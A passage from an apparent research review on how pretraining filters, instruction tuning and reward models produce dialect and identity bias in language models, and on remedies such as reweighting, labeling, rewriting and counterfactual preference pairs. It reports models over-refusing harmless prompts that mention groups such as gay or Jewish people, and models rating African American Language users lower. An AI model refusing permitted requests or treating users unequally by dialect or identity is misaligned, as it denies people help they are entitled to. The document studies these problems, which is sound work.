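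The comparison covers all of OpenAI's tuning, including the example answers that contractors wrote, so it cannot isolate the reward model's effect. It also does not vary a filter. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that filtering and human feedback both remove open racism because developers know to look for it, while nothing in the pipeline targets prejudice about dialect. They did not test this, but it fits the Starling result. Annotators probably judged many answers that named Black people and very few that guessed at the character of someone who tweets in AAL.

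Larger models in the study predicted AAL text better but showed more covert prejudice. If that holds generally, a developer who relaxed a filter to let in more AAL could lower the model's prediction loss without reducing its prejudice.

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, tested Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model on the same 2,019 pairs. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. All three tended to rate SAE tweets higher on good traits and lower on bad ones. Most differences were small to moderate, and those for "articulation" were among the largest, at 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations. When the models were given both versions side by side, the differences generally grew, by 52% on average for DeepSeek-V3, though not in every Llama version tested. Preference data usually consist of side-by-side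 comparisons, so an AI judge might penalize AAL more when choosing between two answers than when rating them one at a time.

Telling the models which dialect they were reading often made the side-by-side differences even larger. Kondapally and colleagues take this as evidence against the assumption that alignment reduces overt bias. But they tested no models from before alignment, and their overt prompts named a dialect, while those used by Hofmann and colleagues named a group of people. A model could have learned to describe African Americans favorably and still rate "AAVE" as unsophisticated. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, report a similar pattern for dialects such as Bavarian, where naming the dialect also produced more bias than using it. Neither study can show which stage of training is responsible.

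### Understanding dialect and replying to it

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* tests models both before and after alignment. Its dialect test used transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints about a secret word, and the model had to guess the word. Before alignment, the Llama models got about 5% right and the Mistral models about 8%, and scores for American, Indian and Nigerian English differed by around one percentage point. After alignment, the largest difference was 17.1 points.

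Nearly all of the increase came from instruction tuning, as with the Mistral gains described earlier. Preference tuning, the step from OpenChat 3.5 to Starling LM that used the reward model, changed little, and none of the changes was significant. The reward model is therefore an unlikely cause of this disparity, but the pretraining data could still have contributed. When a model fails 92% of the time in every dialect, a gap between dialects is hard to see. Instruction tuning may have taught the models to play the game, which exposed a difference in what they had learned about each dialect from pretraining.

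The same researchers found that alignment improved reading comprehension in most of the nine languages they tested, although the developers had aimed at English. About 13% of the instruction data for one model, Tülu, was in other languages, and that model improved in all nine. English still gained most, so the gap remained. Nobody has reported how much AAL an instruction dataset contains and also tested a model on AAL before and after alignment.

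More recent models still do worse on AAL. Elle tested Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and GPT-5.5 models on the parallel reasoning problems and found lower accuracy on the AAL versions in every family. In nine of the smaller instruction-tuned models, accuracy fell by an average of 3.1 percentage points. Scrambling characters in the SAE versions or translating them into other languages lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points, so unusual spelling alone does not explain the drop on AAL. Without the same test on the pretrained versions, it is unclear whether alignment made the drop larger or smaller.

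Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, looked at open-ended replies. They sent GPT-3.5 Turbo about 50 informal messages in each of ten varieties of English and counted distinctive features of the variety in the messages and the replies:

| Variety | Features in messages | Features in replies | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 295 | 230 | 78% |
| Standard British | 291 | 210 | 72% |
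| Indian | 73 | 12 | 16% |
| Nigerian | 44 | 5.5 | 13% |
| African American | 63 | 2 | 3% |
| Jamaican | 51 | 1 | 2% |

A model that always replied in SAE would score well on that row whatever the user wrote, so the 78% does not mean that the model adapted to Americans. Among the non-standard varieties, those with more potential speakers kept more of their features. Fleisig and colleagues think this may reflect how much training text exists, which would make it an effect of the starting probabilities. A reward penalty on dialect or instruction data written in SAE would produce the same table. The study can't separate these explanations because it has no version of the model from before alignment.

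Native speakers of each variety then rated the replies. On average, speakers of the non-standard varieties rated the replies to their variety 25% more demeaning, 19% more stereotyping and 15% more condescending than speakers of the two standard varieties rated theirs. AAL was an exception on stereotyping, and its speakers were among those who found the replies least demeaning. Different people rated each variety, so some of the differences may come from the raters. Asking the model to imitate the user's style made stereotyping worse. When GPT-4 imitated the user, the gap between standard and non-standard varieties narrowed, but only because its replies to standard English became much more stereotyping.

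### Refusals set off by identity terms

An aligned model can also penalize an identity term by refusing to answer. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, wrote 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. One group of 25 asks about absurd discrimination against real groups, such as "Why can gay people not time-travel?" Another 25 ask about real discrimination against absurd groups, such as why white grapes should not have kids. The table counts full and partial refusals together:

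| Model | Real group, absurd discrimination | Absurd group, real discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with its original system prompt | 40% | 76% |
| Llama 2 without a system prompt | 36% | 56% |
| Mistral 7B without a system prompt | 0% | 12% |
| Mistral 7B with a safety prompt | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 8% |

Llama 2 refused prompts about grapes more often than prompts about gay people. Discrimination-related wording seems to have triggered refusals at least as much as the name of a group did. Each cell has 25 prompts, so a single prompt changes the refusal rate by four percentage points, but the difference is large.

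In the two Mistral rows, adding a system prompt, a set of instructions that a developer places before the conversation, raised refusals about real groups from none to 40%. The model's weights did not change, so neither a filter nor a reward model can explain the difference. This is a reason to be careful about attributing refusals to training. Röttger and colleagues suspect that certain words appeared mostly in unsafe prompts in Llama 2's safety training, but they could not check because Meta had not published the data. The experiment by Chehbouni and colleagues, which removed preference pairs with identity terms from the training of older models, remains better evidence for that explanation.

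These are 2023 models, but the problem persists in some newer ones. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight instruction-tuned models. On harmless prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about social groups, Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6% overall, 11.5% of those about Latino people and 16.3% of those about Jewish people. Llama 3 8B refused to answer a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. Falcon and Jais models were similarly cautious, but Qwen models refused much less. On XSTest's harmless prompts, the refusal rate was 4.2% for Llama 3 8B and 0.4% for Qwen 2.5 7B. The ToxiGen prompts for different groups differ in more than the group mentioned, so part of the difference in refusal rates between groups may come from other content in the prompts.

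Refusal rates stayed similar across generations of Llama and of Qwen, and Al Hasan and Biswas infer that post-training affects these rates more than architecture or size does. That is plausible, but models in a family also share a developer's approach to pretraining data. Because the study included no purely pretrained models, pretraining data filters could explain the stability within families as well as reward models could. The difference in refusal rates between families was also not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

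In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared the effects of stating an identity and writing in a dialect associated with it. They asked two models to complete sentences from Wikipedia. Some prompts began with a line such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive", and others phrased the request in AAL or Singaporean English. Only Gemma 3 12B ever failed to comply. It did so 7.5 percentage points more often when the user claimed to be Black rather than white, and AAL phrasing almost removed the difference. The researchers describe this as dialect bypassing a safety filter that reacts to identity terms.

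In their own breakdown of 1,743 failures, only 38 were outright refusals, and the white profile had the most, with 15. The rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, which is a reasonable response to half a sentence. The Black profile drew 630 evasions, the white and Singaporean profiles averaged about 424 each, and the AAL phrasing drew 116. A plain SAE request with no introduction drew 95. Most of the increase therefore came from adding any personal introduction, and the apparent advantage of dialect came mainly from not having one. The extra 200 or so evasions for the Black profile are still unequal treatment of the same request. To test whether that inequality existed before alignment, one could run the prompts on the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, with several examples of completed sentences so that the pretrained version can do the task.

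## Changing the filter, the base model or the reward model

Developers can try to prevent spurious penalties by changing what a filter removes, what they do with flagged text, which base model they use or how they train the reward model. Researchers have tested most of these changes for other purposes, such as keeping weapons knowledge out of a model or making an image generator less biased. But some studies have measured bias in the reward model itself, mainly when testing changes to the preference data and, to a lesser extent, when comparing base models.

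### Checking the cutoff

A developer can measure how much harmless text a filter removes from each group at several cutoffs. Suppose that a toxicity filter removes 12% of harmless AAL pages and 2% of harmless SAE pages at a cutoff of 0.5, and 3% and 0.5% at a cutoff of 0.8. At both cutoffs, the filter is six times as likely to remove a harmless AAL page as a harmless SAE page, but the AAL share of the harmless text falls by about 10% at 0.5 and only about 2.5% at 0.8. A looser cutoff can therefore prevent most of the fall in AAL's share without making the classifier any fairer, though it also lets in more abuse.

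Strict cutoffs can also reduce general ability. When Longpre and colleagues filtered C4 with Perspective API, a cutoff of 0.5 removed 24% of the data and lowered average performance on question-answering tests by 2.0%. A cutoff of 0.95 removed 2% of the data and raised performance by 0.2%. They note that stricter cutoffs may lower performance simply because they leave less training data.

A word search is enough for a first count of identity terms. Dialect is harder to count because the usual estimator works poorly on web pages. For the same reason, a developer can't yet set separate cutoffs for AAL and SAE, so they would need AAL speakers to read a sample of what the filter removed.

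### Reweighting what remains

If a filter has removed too much of one group's text, the developer can give the remaining text more weight in training. OpenAI did this with pictures when it prepared the training data for DALL-E 2, an image generator. Its filters for sexual and violent images had reduced the frequency of "woman" in captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. When asked for "a ceo", a model trained on the filtered data drew almost only men, while one trained on the unfiltered data drew some women.

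To find the weights, OpenAI trained a classifier to tell whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, using equal samples of both. The weight of image $x$ is

$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid x)}{P(\text{filtered} \mid x)}.$$

In OpenAI's illustration, the data starts with equal numbers of cats and dogs, and a filter removes half the cats and three quarters of the dogs, leaving one dog for every two cats. A classifier that recognizes only the animal would give dogs a weight of $0.5/0.333 = 1.5$ and cats a weight of $0.5/0.667 = 0.75$. Each dog then counts twice as much as each cat, which restores the original balance.

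The classifier has to be fairly weak. If it could predict exactly which images the filter rejects, it would estimate that every surviving image is overrepresented in the filtered data by the same factor, so all the weights would be equal and reweighting would change nothing. OpenAI used a simple classifier that picks up broad categories, and the weighted frequencies of the two words in the training data ended up within about 1% of their original values. OpenAI also reports that the retrained model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the biased examples it had found.

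The same method could work for text, but only if enough good text survives the filter. C4's blocklist kept 62.8% of documents labeled AAL and 92.4% of the others, so giving the surviving AAL documents a weight of about 1.5 would restore the balance. The educational filter behind FineWeb-Edu kept about one in 800 AAL documents and one in 27 of the others, so the weight would have to be about 30. Counting a document 30 times could lead the model to memorize it. OpenAI found that internal predecessors of DALL-E 2 sometimes reproduced training images that had many near-duplicates. Reweighting would also multiply any surviving machine-written imitations of AAL, and it can't restore grammatical constructions that appeared only in the removed pages.

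The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that OpenAI later relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added specific ones for categories such as graphic sexualization and hateful imagery. OpenAI says this enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against generating women, but gives no figures. By default, the new model disproportionately depicted women and people who looked white and young. The less biased filters did not by themselves produce a balanced model, so OpenAI had ChatGPT add more varied descriptions to users' requests.

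### Filters for dangerous knowledge

Some recent filters remove information that could help someone build a weapon but leave in offensive language. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text without certain kinds of biology. A blocklist first flags documents with at least two listed terms, such as "pathogen", and a classifier then selects which of these to remove. Because the classifier runs on only a small part of the corpus, the filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

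C4's blocklist could have worked this way too. A page containing a listed word, such as a sex education leaflet, would then have gone to a classifier instead of being removed automatically, though the result would still have depended on the classifier.

A filter with a narrow target can still remove a lot of text. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately filtered too much rather than too little, and the version that used only the blocklist removed 8.42% of pretraining documents, compared with 4% to 5% for the toxicity filters described earlier. In the final stage of training, adding the classifier cut the share removed from 9.36% to 4.96%. They found no loss of unrelated abilities, but did not test the models on dialect or identity terms. A biology filter could affect these too, for example by removing pages about HIV that discuss gay men's health. In describing GRAM, an experimental alternative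 to filtering, Anthropic says that some dual-use capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

Anthropic's filtering experiment shows why developers need to test the trained model as well as the classifier. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of detecting information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The most accurate classifier on their test documents was a large model following written instructions. But when they used it as a second check on a smaller fine-tuned classifier, the language model trained on the filtered data knew slightly more about the dangerous topics than one trained without filtering. They suspect that their test documents, which a language model had written, were too unlike real web pages.

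The fine-tuned classifier worked better by itself. It lowered accuracy on dangerous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so this removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. The model did not get significantly worse at general knowledge, code or prose. Chen and colleagues chose the cutoff by plotting dangerous knowledge against five useful abilities. A developer could add prediction loss on AAL, or on harmless text about particular groups, to the same plot.

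It is unclear how far commercial developers have moved toward narrow filters. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI's documentation for an open-weight model, which mentions filtering for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". That wording could also cover broader filters. Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's coauthors, told the magazine that companies are "incredibly secretive" about this part of their work.

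### Labeling flagged text

A developer can also keep flagged text and label it. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) used Detoxify to score each sentence in a sample of the Pile. The researchers put one marker before acceptable sentences and another before the rest, then trained a model with 124 million parameters on all of the text. To get acceptable text, they started generation with the first marker. The output had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained without markers.

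Labeling does not stop a classifier's mistakes from affecting the output. For any term $t$,

$$\frac{P(t \mid \text{acceptable})}{P(t)} = \frac{P(\text{acceptable} \mid t)}{P(\text{acceptable})}.$$

If Detoxify rejected 60% of sentences containing "gay" and 10% of all sentences, the word would be $0.4/0.9 = 0.44$ times as common after the "acceptable" marker as in the whole corpus. Removing the rejected sentences would reduce its frequency in the remaining text by the same factor. Korbak and colleagues also used Detoxify to score the finished model, so part of the improvement could come from avoiding harmless words that Detoxify scores as toxic.

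Labeling text instead of removing it keeps both the harmless and the hostile uses of the word in the training data, which should help a reward model built on the base model tell them apart. But the base model also learns to predict when a "rejected" marker is coming. The reward model's scoring layer could use that prediction, and labeling would then pass on the classifier's mistakes more directly than removal does. Testing this would require building reward models on base models trained with labeling and with removal, and Korbak and colleagues studied only the language models.

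### Rewriting flagged text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rated web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 and had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite the unsafe ones, keeping their subject matter but adding explanations and context. They turned the most harmful pages, rated 4 or 5, into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and then into educational texts about why the request was wrong. They also put warning tags in unsafe passages so that they could later steer the model away from text likely to contain a tag.

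They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and gave them the usual safety training. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary math problems, which can wear such training away, and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests:

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages rated 0 | 43.8% |
| Pages rated 0 and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
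| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |
| The full method, with warning tags | about 8% |

Keeping only the safest pages made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues think the model had seen too little unsafe text to learn how to respond to it. The later rows don't isolate the benefit of keeping flagged material, because those models were also trained on a lot of new text written to teach good behavior. *Alignment Pretraining* supports a similar approach of adding more positive examples, giving bad ones new context, and removing only especially harmful text.

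When a filter wrongly flags a page, rewriting the page loses less than deleting it, because the subject survives. The rewrite can still drop the identity term, though. In one example from Maini and colleagues, a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, refers to "the Black victims". In the rewritten version, a parent tells a child that some people once did "very hurtful things to others". The part of the rewrite that they print mentions racism, but it leaves out the word "Black" and the place and date of the lynchings. If this is typical, a rewritten corpus could lose many harmless mentions of a group even though every page has a replacement. Counting identity terms before and after rewriting would show whether it is typical.

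Adding rewritten sentences can also rebalance pretraining text. Trhlik and colleagues copied every sentence with a gendered word and swapped the gender in the copy, which made their corpus 59% larger. This clearly reduced stereotypes, while adding the same number of random duplicates reduced them only a little. The models trained on each corpus lost some language ability at first, but the one trained on swapped sentences nearly caught up after longer training. The method suits gender better than dialect, because swapping "he" for "she" is much easier than writing convincing AAL.

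### Whether to remove text at all

The best argument for removal is that a model can't reveal what it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing biology by fine-tuning their filtered models on 300 million tokens about it. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, whereas earlier safeguards added after pretraining had usually failed within a few hundred. Chen and colleagues point out that labeling lacks this benefit, because the model still learns the dangerous facts and a user might find a way to extract them.

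Later training also doesn't seem to fully replace changes to pretraining. Korbak and colleagues pretrained a model normally, then fine-tuned it with their markers on 1.6 billion tokens, about half the amount used for pretraining. It remained more toxic than the model that had seen the markers from the start. In Maini and colleagues' experiment, all the models looked safe immediately after safety training, but fine-tuning on math made the ordinary model comply with harmful requests nearly four times as often. These results favor intervening during pretraining, though in both cases the successful method kept the flagged material in some form.

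OpenAI said it preferred to filter too much because it can teach a model more later, but making one forget is much harder. It accepted that most of the roughly 5% of images it removed for DALL-E 2 broke none of its rules. For text about a minority group, this reasoning assumes that someone will notice what the model is missing and teach it later.

The case for keeping text in the pretraining data is strongest for offensive language. Toxicity filters make models write less abuse, but also make them worse at recognizing it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* found that some exposure to toxic text made later detoxification more effective. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering worked much better for biology because precise facts come from a small number of documents, so removing those documents removes the facts. Being abusive requires no precise knowledge, and a model can learn it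 from many kinds of text.

Rathi and Radford offer a related explanation in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). They removed individual tokens about a subject, such as medicine, instead of whole documents. The filtered models recognized the subject almost as well as an unfiltered model and learned more easily to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford think this is because the models only had to separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. Separating tokens this way doesn't help a model recognize toxicity, since words that appear in insults, such as "gay", also appear in harmless text.

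Another objection is political. *Position* (2026), a paper on the misuse of alignment methods, points out that people can also use data filters to suppress information deliberately. Someone who filters a public dataset can affect models whose developers don't know about the filtering. A government that wanted chatbots to avoid the subject of gay people could use the same tools that now remove such text by accident.

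These arguments suggest treating the two kinds of filter differently. Removing a narrow set of dangerous facts has a clear benefit, although O'Brien warns that attackers can still supply the missing information in a prompt. Removing offensive language has a smaller benefit, and the false positives fall more heavily on particular groups, so looser cutoffs, labels or careful rewriting look like better choices. That conclusion rests mostly on small models and on tests of toxicity and safety, and rewriting could create new gaps.

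### Changing the preference data

Preference data can correct a penalty whether or not the filter caused it. One method is to add counterfactual pairs as ties, with each version marked as chosen half the time. The average loss on such a pair is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-\Delta),$$

which is smallest when the reward gap $\Delta$ is zero.

The number of ties needed depends on what the reward model can recognize. In the invented harmlessness dataset, annotators chose the response with a group's name 70 times and rejected it 430 times, which gave a gap of −1.8 for a model that detected only the name. With $n$ ties added, the gap becomes

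$$d = \ln\frac{70 + n/2}{430 + n/2}.$$

A thousand ties reduce it to about −0.5, and it takes roughly 6,700 to reach −0.1. By then this crude model has almost stopped penalizing insults as well. A reward model that can recognize insults avoids this problem, because the ties affect only its score for harmless mentions. The repair is therefore safer and needs fewer ties when the base model separates abuse from neutral use.

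Ties are less suitable for dialect because they would teach the reward model to be indifferent between AAL and SAE replies, which isn't what most surveyed AAL speakers asked for. A better method is to translate both responses in an existing pair and keep the original choice. The model then learns to rank content the same way in both dialects, without learning to prefer either dialect. People would have to write the translations, since automatic respelling produces text that AAL speakers dislike.

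Kumar and colleagues tested a similar approach with identity statements. It greatly reduced the statements' effect on accuracy but tripled the number of training examples. Adding more ordinary preference data is less reliable, because it would repeat any bias already in the annotators' choices. About 100,000 pairs narrowed the difference between Llama- and Gemma-based reward models, but the Qwen-based one remained different. Christian and colleagues also caution that they tracked only two kinds of value, and that correcting many at once may take more data.

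### Choosing a base model and auditing the result

Changing the base model requires no new annotation, but the developer gets a different set of unknown filters along with everything else that differs. Kumar and colleagues' results show how much the choice can matter. Five of their reward models, all trained on the same legal advice data, had almost identical accuracy, between 79.1% and 79.5%. The average effect of identity statements on that accuracy varied much more:

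| Base model | Effect of gender statements | Effect of racial statements |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.3 points | 5.4 points |
| Falcon 7B | 6.2 points | 6.9 points |
| Llama 7B | 9.6 points | 11.8 points |
| Flan-T5-Large | 11.0 points | 12.3 points |
| GPT-J 6B | 13.9 points | 12.5 points |

A developer who compared only accuracy would have no reason to prefer Llama 2 to GPT-J, although the statements affected the GPT-J model more than twice as much. These are single training runs, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

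O'Brien and colleagues have released base models trained with and without their biology filter. Outsiders could use these models to test a filter's effect on reward gaps. A difference would show that a filter can affect how a reward model treats text the filter was never meant to target. Finding no difference would be weak evidence about toxicity filters, which change the text around identity terms much more directly. Tests of toxicity filters could start with the small models that Trhlik and colleagues used, which take about 30 hours of GPU time per pretraining run, though they may be too small to make good reward models.

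Auditing a finished reward model costs far less than any of this, because the model only has to score text. If the score gaps between the two versions in each counterfactual pair follow a bell curve, about 800 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting an average gap one tenth the size of their standard deviation, at the usual 5% significance level. Most of the dialect effects reported so far are at least that large. The main expense is paying people to write the pairs and confirm that both versions are equally good. A developer can then use the same pairs to test every candidate, including a reward model from another company whose training data outsiders can't inspect.
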